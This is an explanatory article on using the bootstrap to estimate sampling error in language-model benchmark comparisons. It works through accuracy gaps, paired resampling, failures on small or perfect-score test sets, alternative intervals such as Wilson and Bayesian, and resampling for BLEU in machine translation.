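# Estimating the sampling error of language-model comparisons with the bootstrap

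## Sampling error and how resampling estimates it

The bootstrap is a statistical method for estimating how far a figure calculated from a sample is likely to be from the figure for the whole population. The Stanford statistician Bradley Efron introduced it in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979). It replaces mathematical derivation with computation. A program draws many new samples of the same size from the original sample, with replacement, recalculates the figure for each one and measures how much the results vary. Researchers use it to attach a margin of error to comparisons of language models, the programs behind systems like ChatGPT.

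Papers often compare language models without estimating sampling error. Two models answer the same few hundred or few thousand questions, and the results table shows the higher score in bold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes this as industry practice, often with no test of whether the lead could be noise. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% report any statistics.

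### A score is an estimate

Suppose that model A answers 68% of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 65%. Model A did better on those questions, but people usually want to know which model does better on questions of that kind. The 1,000 questions are only a sample, and another 1,000 might have given A a lead of four points or one point, or might have put B ahead.

The *evaluation set* is the N texts, questions or tasks on which the models are tested. We treat these as a random draw from a larger *population of texts*, which Miller asks the reader to imagine as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". A *comparison statistic* is any number computed from two or more models on the evaluation set, such as the accuracy gap in this case, a difference between translation scores, or a distance between two models. The *sampling error* is the difference between the statistic's value on the evaluation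 set and its value on the population, of which we can observe only the first. The *standard error* is the typical size of the sampling error, expressed as a standard deviation. If we could repeatedly draw fresh evaluation sets of N texts from the population and compute the statistic on each, the standard deviation of the results would be the standard error.

Someone who cares only about the 1,000 questions needs a different calculation. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, calls performance on the fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for the choice of questions, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.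 Estimates of benchmark accuracy still have some uncertainty because a model usually picks its words partly at random and may get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

Resampling texts estimates the sampling error of generalized accuracy, and the estimate includes run-to-run noise without a separate step. Miller splits each score into a mean for that question plus a random component. Both parts vary from question to question, so the spread of the recorded scores already reflects both.

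### Redrawing the evaluation set

Drawing fresh evaluation sets from the population is what Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls the ideal world. It is out of reach, because there is only one evaluation set and more questions cost money or do not exist. Efron's idea was to draw from the best available stand-in for the population, which is the evaluation set itself:

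1. Treat the evaluation set as if it were the whole population, and give each of its N texts the same probability, 1/N.
2. Draw N texts from it at random, putting each one back before drawing the next.
3. Recompute the comparison statistic on the redrawn texts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and take the standard deviation of the B values.

One pass through steps 2 and 3 is a *bootstrap trial*. The trials differ because the texts are drawn with replacement; N draws without replacement would return the same set every time. With replacement, some texts appear two or three times and about 37% do not appear at all. The resample size normally equals N because the scatter of a statistic depends on the number of texts used to compute it, and the aim is to find the scatter for N texts.

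The models run once. Their scores on each text are saved in a file, and each trial only picks rows from that file. For an accuracy gap on 1,000 questions, a present-day computer runs a thousand trials in a fraction of a second. In 1979, Efron put the cost of 1,000 trials on 40 data points at $4.00 of time on Stanford's mainframe.

If the evaluation set had exactly the same make-up as the population, redrawing from it would be the same as drawing fresh sets, and the scatter would be exactly right. The match is never exact, but a large random draw comes close, so the scatter should be close too. Efron checked this on a case with a known answer, a simple classifier fitted to two groups of ten points each. The statistic was the amount by which the classifier's apparent error rate understated its real one, and its true standard deviation was 0.143. Over 100 simulated data sets, the bootstrap estimates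 of that standard deviation averaged 0.131, and they varied from one data set to the next with a standard deviation of 0.016. The estimates were slightly too small on average but quite usable, given that each came from only twenty data points.

The bootstrap uses the width of the scatter across the redrawn sets to estimate the sampling error. The redrawn sets cannot improve the original estimate, because the bootstrap values scatter around the observed statistic and not around the population value. If A leads by 3 points on the evaluation set and by 1 point in the population, the values will centre on 3 however many sets are drawn. Hesterberg writes that some people suspect the method of making data out of nothing, which would be a fair objection if the redrawn sets were used to improve the estimate.

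### What more trials can reduce

It is tempting to think that a comparison becomes more trustworthy with every trial that one adds. This confuses three quantities.

The sampling error in A's lead is the observed lead of 3 points minus the lead in the population. It is a single number, fixed once the questions are picked, but we don't know it. If we did, we could subtract it from the observed lead to get the population lead.

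The *conditional error* is the typical deviation of the resampled statistic from the observed one while the evaluation set stays fixed. In principle, it can be calculated exactly. Suppose an evaluation set has three questions, and A beats B on one and ties on the other two, so the observed lead is 1/3. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely ways to redraw three questions with replacement. Eight give a lead of 0, twelve give 1/3, six give 2/3 and one gives 1. The standard deviation of these 27 leads is 0.27. This is the ideal bootstrap value, the one that infinitely many random trials would give. With N questions there are N^N ordered redraws. For 1,000 questions, that is a 1 followed by 3,000 zeros, which is too many to list.

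One runs B random trials instead, and their standard deviation differs slightly from the conditional error. This difference is the *simulation error*, the only one of the three that vanishes as B grows. Shalizi's textbook chapter *The Bootstrap* (2024) similarly explains that enough replications can make simulation error arbitrarily small, but a "statistical error" remains because the data in hand are not the true source of the data.

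Efron and Gong (1983), in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*, generated 200 data sets of 14 pairs each from a known population, bootstrapped the correlation coefficient of each, and compared the estimated standard errors with the true one, 0.218. The estimates had a root mean squared error of 0.067 with 128 bootstrap trials and 0.064 with 512, and infinitely many trials would have given 0.063. So almost all of the error came from having only 14 pairs, and more trials could not reduce that part. Efron's classifier experiment gave a similar result, in which unlimited trials in place of 100 would have cut the scatter of the bootstrap's estimate of the average shortfall from 0.026 to 0.023.

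Running many bootstrap trials is still worthwhile, because they take little computer time and, as Hesterberg argues, two people who analyse the same data should not get noticeably different answers. But the error they agree on is still conditional on that one evaluation set.

### The formula for a difference of means

A few lines of algebra give the conditional error of an accuracy gap, without simulation. Let dᵢ be A's score minus B's score on text i. With right-or-wrong questions, dᵢ is 1 where only A is right, −1 where only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The observed gap g is the average of the dᵢ.

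Within a trial, each of the N draws picks one of the values d₁, …, d_N with equal probability. A single draw therefore has mean g and variance

(1/N) Σ (dᵢ − g)².

The draws are independent, so the variance of their sum is N times as large. The gap in the trial is that sum divided by N, and dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N². Hence

conditional variance = (1/N²) × N × (1/N) Σ (dᵢ − g)² = (1/N²) Σ (dᵢ − g)².

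Efron and Gong give this formula for the mean of any sample. The conditional error is its square root. Miller's paired standard error, the usual textbook one, has N(N − 1) in the denominator where the bootstrap has N². The bootstrap value is therefore √((N − 1)/N) times Miller's, which makes it 5% too small at N = 10 but only 0.05% too small at N = 1,000.

Miller concludes that bootstrapping is unnecessary for ordinary averages over many questions and worthwhile only with a complicated estimator or sampling scheme. That is right for plain means, but the mean is still the best example for showing how the bootstrap works, because the result can be checked against the standard error formula. The same four steps apply unchanged to statistics that have no such formula.

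The formula also shows how the error shrinks. Let s² stand for (1/N) Σ (dᵢ − g)², the average squared deviation of a text's difference from the gap. Then

standard error ≈ s/√N.

As more texts are added, s settles near its population value rather than shrinking toward zero, so the sampling error falls in proportion to 1/√N. Four times as many texts halve the error, and a hundred times as many cut it to a tenth. Each further gain in precision therefore takes many more texts.

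### A worked example

Here are the 1,000 questions from above in detail, with g = 0.03.

| Outcome | Questions | dᵢ | (dᵢ − g)² | Sum over questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.54 |
| Only A right | 80 | 1 | 0.9409 | 75.27 |
| Only B right | 50 | −1 | 1.0609 | 53.05 |
| Neither right | 270 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.24 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 129.10 |

Dividing 129.1 by 1,000² gives a variance of 0.000129, whose square root is 0.0114, so A leads by 3 points with a standard error of 1.14 points. Nearly all of the 129.1 comes from the 130 questions on which the models disagree. The other 870 questions reflect how hard the benchmark is but provide almost no evidence about which model is better.

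A simulation with B = 1,000 would return a value within a few hundredths of a point of 1.14. The evaluation set contributes more uncertainty. Another thousand questions could easily produce 120 or 140 disagreements, and the formula would give 1.09 or 1.18 if the gap stayed at 3 points.

All of this assumes *paired resampling*, in which both models get the same redrawn questions within a trial. If the questions were instead redrawn independently for A and B, the variance of the difference would be the sum of the two models' variances, each p(1 − p)/N, where p is the model's share of right answers. The standard error would then be √((0.68 × 0.32 + 0.65 × 0.35)/1,000), or 2.11 points, almost double the paired value.

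The reason is that many questions are easy for both models and many are hard for both. When a trial draws a lot of hard ones, both scores fall and the gap barely changes. Miller expresses this as a covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. The paired variance is the sum of the two separate variances minus twice the covariance between the models' scores. In the example, before dividing by N, that is 0.4451 − 2 × 0.158 = 0.1291, matching the table. Without pairing, the comparison would need about 3.4 times as many questions to be equally precise.

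In code, pairing means drawing one list of question identifiers per trial and using it for every model. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of language models' internal states, did this with 49 identifiers and 2,000 trials. Pairing is impossible when developers publish only an overall accuracy and not the result on each question. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, has unpaired tests for that situation, but they are less likely than paired tests to detect a small lead.

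The 95% *percentile interval* is the range of bootstrap values that remains after removing the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. For A's lead, it runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points. This range excludes zero, so the questions are decent evidence that A is better in the population, but the size of its lead is still very uncertain. Unpaired resampling would give an interval from about −1.1 to 7.1 points, which includes zero, so the same data would seem not to show which model is better.

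Current benchmark papers use much the same method. *TerraBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on Earth-system data, bootstrapped the paired differences between models by resampling the benchmark items 2,000 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Qwen3.5-35B by 0.193 on a score for tool use, with a percentile interval from 0.172 to 0.214.

Shalizi prefers a variant, the basic interval, which reflects the percentile interval around the observed value and is usually more accurate. The two intervals are the same when the bootstrap values are symmetric around the observed gap, as they very nearly are here.

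With the same proportions but 100 questions, the standard error is 3.59 points, which is larger than the 3-point lead, and the interval runs from about −4 to 10. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.36 points and the interval runs from roughly 2.3 to 3.7. The 3-point lead equals two standard errors at about 574 questions. A 1-point lead with the same rate of disagreement equals two standard errors at about 5,200.

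### Conditions

The argument assumes that the texts are independent draws from the population. Ten questions about the same passage provide less information than ten unrelated ones, so resampling them individually underestimates the sampling error. Few benchmarks are random samples, so the population is whatever the evaluation set happens to represent. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a reliability audit of language models, notes that its intervals cover sampling variability given the data used, not how the results would change with other datasets or families of prompts.

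The statistic also has to vary smoothly with the data, so that swapping a few texts changes it only a little. An average does this, but a median does so less well in small samples. Hesterberg shows that with 15 data points the bootstrap median is always one of the original values, so the bootstrap distribution is a few spikes, while the true one is a smooth curve. The bootstrap fails altogether for the maximum of a sample. Which model scores best can similarly change abruptly when a few texts are swapped.

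Finally, N must not be tiny. Small samples tend to vary less than the population, so the bootstrap tends to underestimate sampling error. The *coverage* of a procedure is the share of its intervals that contain the population value. In the lecture notes *Statistical Inference*, Konstantin Zuev (2016) tested coverage on enrolment figures for 354 American colleges and universities, for which he could compute the true value. Of 100 nominal 95% intervals from samples of ten, 71 contained it with one kind of bootstrap interval and 69 with another. With samples of 100, the counts rose to 83 and 86, still short of 95. This is a hard case because the figures include an extreme outlier, and right-or-wrong scores cannot contain a value that extreme. But Arawjo, whose simulations use the kinds of data that AI evaluations produce, warns against bootstrap intervals below about 100 items, and his software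 reports no statistics below 15.

When questions are scored right or wrong, the bootstrap estimate depends on the number of questions on which the two models disagree. The example has 13 of these at N = 100. If the models disagree on 13% of the population, about one in sixteen evaluation sets of 20 questions will contain no disagreements. Every trial then gives a gap of exactly zero, so the bootstrap standard error is also zero, whatever the value of B.

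## The accuracy gap between two models on one benchmark

Most comparisons of language models use the accuracy gap, which is the share of questions that model A got right minus the share that model B got right. This gap is the easiest statistic to bootstrap, but it needs the bootstrap least because its standard error has a simple formula, s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the per-question differences in score and N is the number of questions. Redrawing the questions 10,000 times gives approximately the same number.

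### What resampling adds to the formula

Resampling also shows the shape of the gap's distribution, but for right-or-wrong questions this can be calculated without simulation. In the example of 1,000 questions, each draw has an 8% chance of picking a question that only A got right, a 5% chance of picking one that only B got right, and an 87% chance of picking one that doesn't affect the gap. The gap in each resample is the number of A-only questions drawn minus the number of B-only questions drawn, divided by 1,000. The multinomial distribution, which extends coin-toss probabilities to more than two outcomes, gives the probability of each possible gap.

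That distribution can differ from a bell curve by being lumpy, because the gap moves in steps of 1/N, or by leaning to one side. Its skewness, which measures lean and is zero for a symmetric curve, is about 0.01 in the example and would be only 0.06 with the same proportions on 45 questions. The shape matters little for a gap like this one, but it matters more for a single model's score near 100%. With 44 of 45 questions right, the skewness is about −1, and a symmetric error bar extends past 100%.

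In 2024, Miller argued that plain averages do not need resampling. At the time, OpenAI's Evals framework bootstrapped its standard errors, while Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute, calculated them with a formula. Miller also criticized Meta's report on its Llama 3 models for using √(p(1 − p)/N) for every score, including scores that give partial credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, partial-credit scores vary less than right-or-wrong scores with the same mean, so Meta's confidence intervals for them were too wide.

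Miller proposed reporting the number of questions and the standard error next to each score and, for each pair of models, the gap, its standard error and the correlation r between their scores. The correlation takes the place of the covariance in the earlier calculation, so a reader can compute the paired standard error from the two separate standard errors without seeing the models' answers. In the 1,000-question example, r is 0.71.

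Researchers who report error bars in 2026 often still resample. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports percentile intervals from 10,000 bootstrap trials for plain accuracies. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) cites Miller's case for statistical rigour and also uses the bootstrap. This is consistent with Miller's advice, because the paper's main measure is an average of F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have no simple error formula. For an accuracy gap, the formula and the bootstrap give similar results on large test sets, and both are unreliable on small ones.

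### Why small sets give intervals that are too narrow

A percentile interval for an average extends about 1.96 bootstrap standard errors to either side, which is too short. The bootstrap standard error is slightly too small because, as already mentioned, it divides by N instead of N − 1. The multiplier 1.96 also assumes that s is known. Because s is estimated from the same few questions, the multiplier should come from Student's t distribution, which gives 2.26 at N = 10 and 2.02 at N = 45. Together, these errors make the interval about 18% too narrow at N = 10 and 4% too narrow at N = 45.

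Another problem with right-or-wrong scores is that the width of the interval depends on the score, so a lucky sample can both raise the score and narrow the interval. Suppose a model's accuracy in the population is 90%, but it gets 44 of 45 questions right because they happen to suit it. The true standard error is 4.5 points, but the bootstrap estimates 2.2, and the interval runs from 93.3% to 100%.

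The binomial formula gives the exact coverage. This model gets 44 or 45 right on 5.2% of sets, and the intervals from those sets lie wholly above 90%. It gets ten or more wrong on 1.2% of sets, and those intervals lie wholly below 90%. The nominal 95% interval therefore has a coverage of 93.6% even with unlimited trials. The shortfall is small, but most of the misses overstate the model's accuracy. An interval that missed 2.5% of the time on each side would be much less misleading.

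*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measures the problem at many accuracy levels. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve, which justifies the usual "plus or minus 1.96 standard errors". The paper's criticism applies to sets of fewer than a few hundred questions, which are common because difficult questions with reliable answers take a lot of work to write. The AIME mathematics competition, a popular benchmark, has 15 problems.

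One simulation drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, it generated 200 artificial sets of answers at each of N = 3, 10, 30 and 100, making 80,000 sets, and it repeated the whole procedure five times. It counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At N = 100, the 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Percentile bootstrap intervals, with 10,000 trials each, also had coverage well below their nominal level. Both kinds were wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved.

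A second experiment simulated two models answering the same questions, with mostly positive correlation between their answers. At small N, the normal and bootstrap intervals again contained the true gap far less often than the nominal rate. Only Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about which accuracies are plausible and update it with the data, came close to that rate.

However, the experiment favored the Bayesian intervals. For a single model, they assumed that every accuracy between 0 and 1 was equally likely, and the experiment drew the true accuracies the same way. This match guarantees the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried mismatched assumptions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones and often did better. The uniform draw also includes many models near 0% or 100%, where intervals for right-or-wrong scores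 are least reliable, so the average overstates the problem for two models with mid-range accuracies.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty*, Zrimšek and Štrumbelj (2024) cover a wider range of sample sizes. They simulated samples of 4 to 256 values from seven distributions, 10,000 times for each combination, and compared eight kinds of bootstrap interval for means, medians, standard deviations, extreme percentiles and correlations. The *bias-corrected and accelerated* (BCa) interval shifts the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to allow for bias and skewness. The *double bootstrap* resamples each resample to find which percentiles would have given the right coverage. Under their "liberal" test, a 95% interval passes if its actual coverage is between about 92.4% and 97.3%. The table gives the share of cases that failed this test, for 90% and 95% intervals together.

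| Sample size | Percentile | BCa | Double bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| 8 | 78% | 89% | 50% |
| 16 | 77% | 69% | 58% |
| 32 | 63% | 63% | 52% |
| 64 | 32% | 35% | 10% |
| 128 | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| 256 | 8% | 6% | 3% |

These failure rates pool easy statistics with hard ones. For means alone, across all sample sizes, the percentile interval failed in 49% of cases and the *studentized* bootstrap in 17%. The studentized bootstrap divides each trial's deviation by that trial's own standard error, which accounts for s being unknown. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj left right-or-wrong data out of the simulation, saying that intervals for proportions work well except with the smallest samples and the most extreme proportions. Bowyer and colleagues' figure for N = 100 suggests this is a little optimistic, and strong models produce extreme proportions on ageing benchmarks.

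### A comparison on 45 questions

The paper by Cohen and colleagues shows how uncertain scores on a small test set can be. They tested a lightweight way of adapting a language model, which adds a fixed number to each word's score whenever the model picks the next word. One of their benchmarks was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, of which they kept 45 for testing. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model scored 22.2%, the adapted version 28.9%, and a version with conventional fine-tuning 31.1%. Each score has a percentile interval of ±13.33 points.

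The scores are 10, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 45, and ±13.33 points is six questions. The three intervals have the same width because a bootstrap score on 45 questions can change only in steps of 2.2 points. All three also contain 25%, the expected score from guessing among GPQA's four options.

Cohen and colleagues count GPQA among the benchmarks on which their method's gain is clearest. They computed a separate interval for each method, and these intervals cannot show whether the gain is clear, because a paired comparison might be much more precise. With the same proportions as in the 1,000-question example, the paired standard error on 45 questions would be 5.4 points, and a lead of three questions, or 6.7 points, would be 1.2 standard errors.

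We can't tell from the totals which questions the methods disagreed on, but the totals limit how strong the paired evidence can be. The evidence is strongest if the adapted model got three extra questions right and lost none. McNemar's test, the standard test for this situation, counts only the questions on which two models disagree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, so all three favor the same model with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. Any other split with the same lead would be weaker evidence. For the fine-tuned model, which has a lead of four questions, the corresponding probability is at least 0.125.

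The bootstrap would require less evidence of a difference than McNemar's test. If the fine-tuned model won four of the 45 questions and lost none, a resample would show no lead only if it included none of those four, which has probability (41/45)⁴⁵, or 1.5%. That is below 2.5%, so the percentile interval would exclude zero, running from 2.2 to 17.8 points. A researcher using the bootstrap would therefore report a clear improvement from four disagreements, while McNemar's test needs at least six, all in the same direction, to reach the usual 5% level.

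None of this means that the method failed. On MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, it raised the score from 30.3% to 33.1%, about three standard errors even without pairing. The 45 GPQA questions are simply too few to confirm a gain of that kind. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% level, Miller gives a sample size that amounts, with one answer per question, to

N = 7.85 × s²/δ².

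With the s² of 0.129 from the earlier example, detecting a gap of 6.7 points takes about 230 questions, and detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 1,130.

### A perfect score

The bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty in a perfect score. If a model gets all 45 questions right, every redrawn set also scores 100%, so the bootstrap standard error is zero. The normal formula also gives zero, because p(1 − p) is zero at p = 1. But the model could still fail on some questions outside the 45. A model with accuracy p gets all 45 right with probability p⁴⁵, which stays above 5% until p drops to 0.936, so the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 6.4%.

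This will often happen with good models. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets a perfect score on 40% of sets of 45 questions, and each of those sets produces an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true accuracy. The interval for the gap between two models also has zero width when they agree on every question, as in the earlier case of 20 questions. After 45 agreements, the models could still disagree on up to 6.4% of the population, and one model could be right and the other wrong on all of those questions.

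De Timmerman and colleagues got zero-width intervals when testing whether models can spot grammatical features of African American English. Of their 100 conversation excerpts, 12 contained the habitual "be", as in "he be walking to school". Several model set-ups found all 12, so their recall, the share of true cases found, was 1.000, with a 95% interval from 1.000 to 1.000. The paper marks such intervals as collapsed. An exact interval for 12 successes out of 12 extends down to about 0.74. One set-up missed a single excerpt, and its interval ran from 0.518 to 1.000.

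These were BCa intervals, which De Timmerman and colleagues had chosen because they allow for skewness near the ceiling. The BCa method adjusts which percentiles of the bootstrap values become the interval's endpoints, but when all the values are the same, so are all the percentiles. The double bootstrap likewise fails, because resampling a perfect set twice gives only perfect sets.

### Exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals

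We can avoid this problem by considering every accuracy that could plausibly have produced the score, including accuracies that differ from the observed one. The *exact* or Clopper–Pearson interval contains every accuracy p for which a score at least as high as the observed one has a probability of at least 2.5%, and so does a score at least as low. The interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

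The *Wilson* interval uses the bell curve, but computes the standard error from the candidate accuracy p, not from the observed score. It keeps every p for which

|observed score − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

At a perfect score, this reduces to p ≥ 1/(1 + 3.84/N), so the lower bound is 92.1% at N = 45. The interval cannot shrink to a single point, because p(1 − p) is positive for every p between 0 and 100%.

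Bowyer and colleagues build their Bayesian interval by first treating all accuracies as equally likely. After S right answers out of N, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The table compares the methods, with values in per cent.

| Method | 45 of 45 right | 44 of 45 right |
|---|---|---|
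| Percentile bootstrap | 100 to 100 | 93.3 to 100 |
| Normal formula | 100 to 100 | 93.5 to 102.1 |
| Wilson | 92.1 to 100 | 88.4 to 99.6 |
| Exact | 92.1 to 100 | 88.2 to 99.9 |
| Bayesian | 92.3 to 99.9 | 88.5 to 99.5 |

The last three rows agree closely, so choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the first two. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval for a single model, and both take one or two lines of code.

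Fewer ready-made methods exist for the gap between two models. When only the two overall accuracies are available, one can draw a few thousand values from each model's beta distribution, subtract them in pairs and take the middle 95% of the differences. When the answers to each question are available, Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 combinations of A's accuracy, B's accuracy and the correlation between them, and weight each combination by how probable it makes the observed answers. This method also gives the probability that A is better than B, which people often mistakenly read into an ordinary 95% interval. It requires an assumption about accuracies and correlations before seeing any data, and that assumption affects the result when there are only a few dozen questions.

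### Randomness in the answers

Miller's split of each score into a mean for the question and a random part also tells how much repeated answers help. Let x be a question's true success rate, which varies from question to question, and let σ² be the variance of one answer's score around it. With K answers to each question, averaged into one score,

variance of the accuracy = (variance of x + average σ²/K)/N.

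Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of x is then 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6, so randomness in the answers causes two-thirds of the total variance when K = 1. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from having only N questions.

Collecting several answers per question can be worthwhile when questions are scarce. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest gap that a study can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

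Repeated answers need some care in the resampling. The right procedure is to average the K answers to each question first and then redraw questions, so that each question brings its average along. Two other procedures look just as reasonable:

- Pooling all K × N answers and redrawing them one by one treats four answers to one question as if they were answers to four questions. With K = 4 and evenly spread success rates, the standard error comes out 29% too small.
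- Redrawing questions and then also redrawing the K answers within each question counts the answer noise twice. In the same case the standard error comes out about 12% too large.

For benchmark accuracy, the score on these particular questions, one keeps the questions fixed and redraws answers alone.

Another way to combine repeated answers is to take a majority vote. De Timmerman and colleagues asked each model five times per excerpt and feature, took the majority answer, and then resampled the excerpts. Their figures apply to the majority vote of five answers, which may be more accurate than a single answer.

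The accuracy gap also depends on randomness in training. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) trained ten copies of each small model from different random starting points. Its bootstrap redraws the test examples 1,000 times, using the same examples for every method, and averages the scores over the ten copies without redrawing the copies. The intervals therefore apply only to those ten copies and leave out training randomness, which by itself gave the baseline's average a standard error of 2.47 points on one language test. The paper's description could also mean that each copy gets its own draw of examples. Averaging over ten independent draws would make the estimated error from the choice of examples up to three times too small, so all ten copies should share one draw.

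Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove the randomness, unless zero is the setting of interest. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most probable next word. In his true-or-false example with evenly spread success rates, this turns every success rate above one half into 1 and every other into 0. The variance of x triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, which is the total variance of a single random answer. The total variance is therefore no lower than before, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it. In another of his examples, temperature zero changes the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

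A model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. Cohen and colleagues found that the way their software grouped questions into batches caused tiny rounding differences. When two candidate words were nearly tied, these differences could change which word the model chose and sometimes the final answer.

### What evaluation software does by default

Most people see whichever error bar their software computes by default. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a framework for very large evaluations that runs 1,000 bootstrap trials by default and reports 95% intervals. The framework offers percentile, BCa and analytic intervals, including the Wilson interval for proportions. For right-or-wrong scores, the paper recommends McNemar's test, using the exact binomial version when the two models' scores differ on fewer than ten questions.

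Those are sensible choices, but the framework's checks are weak evidence about small accuracy comparisons. Mitra measured coverage on data from a log-normal distribution, which is skewed and continuous. The percentile interval's coverage was 91.2% at 50 items, 93.8% at 200 and 94.6% at 1,000, while BCa's was already 94.3% at 50. Log-normal values have no maximum, so BCa's advantage in this test does not carry over to a model with a perfect score. The paper's worked example specifies BCa for a set of metrics that includes exact-match accuracy. This is harmless for the example's 10,000 items and 23.4% score, but BCa would give the collapsed interval on 45 items all answered correctly.

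Mitra also reports that McNemar's test gave false alarms in 4.9% of 10,000 comparisons between models with identical outputs. This cannot be right as described, because identical outputs leave no disagreements to test. The simulated models presumably had equal accuracy but different answers.

For a plain accuracy, the Wilson interval would be a better default than any bootstrap because it is reliable at any sample size and takes no extra work.

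## BLEU differences between translation systems

Researchers in language technology adopted the bootstrap largely because of machine translation, where the usual score, BLEU, has no simple formula for its sampling error. BLEU measures how many word sequences a system's output shares with a human reference translation.

### Why a formula is hard to find

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. For each length n from 1 to 4, let mₙ be the number of n-grams in the output that match the reference, and let tₙ be the number of all n-grams in the output, both added up over the whole evaluation set. The precision pₙ is mₙ/tₙ, and

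BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The brevity penalty BP equals 1 if the output has at least as many words as the reference. If the output has only c words and the reference has r, BP equals e^(1 − r/c). Without this penalty, a system could score well by translating only the easy passages. Researchers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100 and report it in BLEU points.

BLEU adds up the counts from all sentences before dividing, so it is not the mean of sentence scores. If 3 of the 10 four-word sequences in one sentence match and none of the 20 in another do, the pooled precision is 3/30, or 10%, while the mean of the two precisions is 15%. The second sentence would have a BLEU score of zero by itself, even if most of its words were right, because BLEU multiplies the precisions for different sequence lengths and the sentence's four-word precision is zero.

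When two systems are compared on accuracy, each question contributes a fixed difference dᵢ, and the error formula follows from those differences. BLEU has no fixed per-sentence differences, because the effect of a sentence's matches on the score depends on the counts from all the other sentences. One can approximate BLEU by a linear function and derive an approximate error, but that requires a new derivation for each metric, which resampling avoids.

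### Resampling the counts

A naive program would rescore 1,000 sets of translations from scratch. Zhang and Vogel (2004), in *Measuring Confidence Intervals for the Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics*, described a faster way, which is now standard:

1. Translate the N sentences once with each system.
2. For each sentence and system, store nine numbers: the four match counts, the four totals (the first of which is the output's length) and the reference length.
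3. Draw N sentence numbers with replacement, and add up the stored numbers for those sentences.
4. Put each system's sums into the BLEU formula and subtract one score from the other.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times.

With 2,000 sentences and 1,000 trials, this takes about 18 million additions per system, which a computer does in well under a second. The shortcut requires that a system translate each sentence the same way regardless of the surrounding sentences. A system that reads whole documents breaks this condition, so one would store and redraw the counts for each document instead.

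### Koehn's check against 30,000 sentences

Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the bootstrap's results are right. He needed several systems of different quality and a very large evaluation set. He trained one kind of system on different source languages, always translating into English, using a collection of parallel texts in 11 European languages. All the systems could then be scored against the same 30,000 English reference sentences. Their BLEU scores ranged from 28.9 for Spanish to 20.2 for Finnish, and he used them as stand-ins for the population values.

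He then split the sentences into 100 sets of 300. When each set consisted of consecutive sentences, the Spanish system's score ranged from 21 to 37. When each set took its sentences from all over the collection, the range was only 27 to 31. Consecutive sentences gave a wider range because they tend to share a topic and a style.

On each scattered set, Koehn ran 1,000 trials and took the 95% percentile interval. The interval was 26.5 to 30.7 for the first set and 27.5 to 33.0 for the second. It contained 28.9 for 97 of the 100 sets. A method with exactly 95% coverage would reach 97 or more about a quarter of the time, so the result is consistent with the nominal level.

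It was a favourable test, though. Evenly scattered sets vary less than random draws, because each one includes a little of every topic. On consecutive blocks, intervals of the same width would have failed badly, since a range of two or three points either side of 21 or 37 comes nowhere near 28.9. Real evaluation sets often consist of a few whole documents, and for those the error from redrawing single sentences is too small. (The remedy is to redraw larger units, which a later section covers.)

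To compare two systems, Koehn used paired resampling and counted how often each system won. If one won at least 95% of the trials, he concluded that it was better. The Spanish system led the Danish one by 2.0 BLEU points on the full 30,000 sentences. It scored higher on 99 of the 100 small sets, but he could draw a conclusion from only 65 of them, and that conclusion was always right. Portuguese led Danish by 0.5 points, and 12 sets led to the right conclusion and one to the wrong one.

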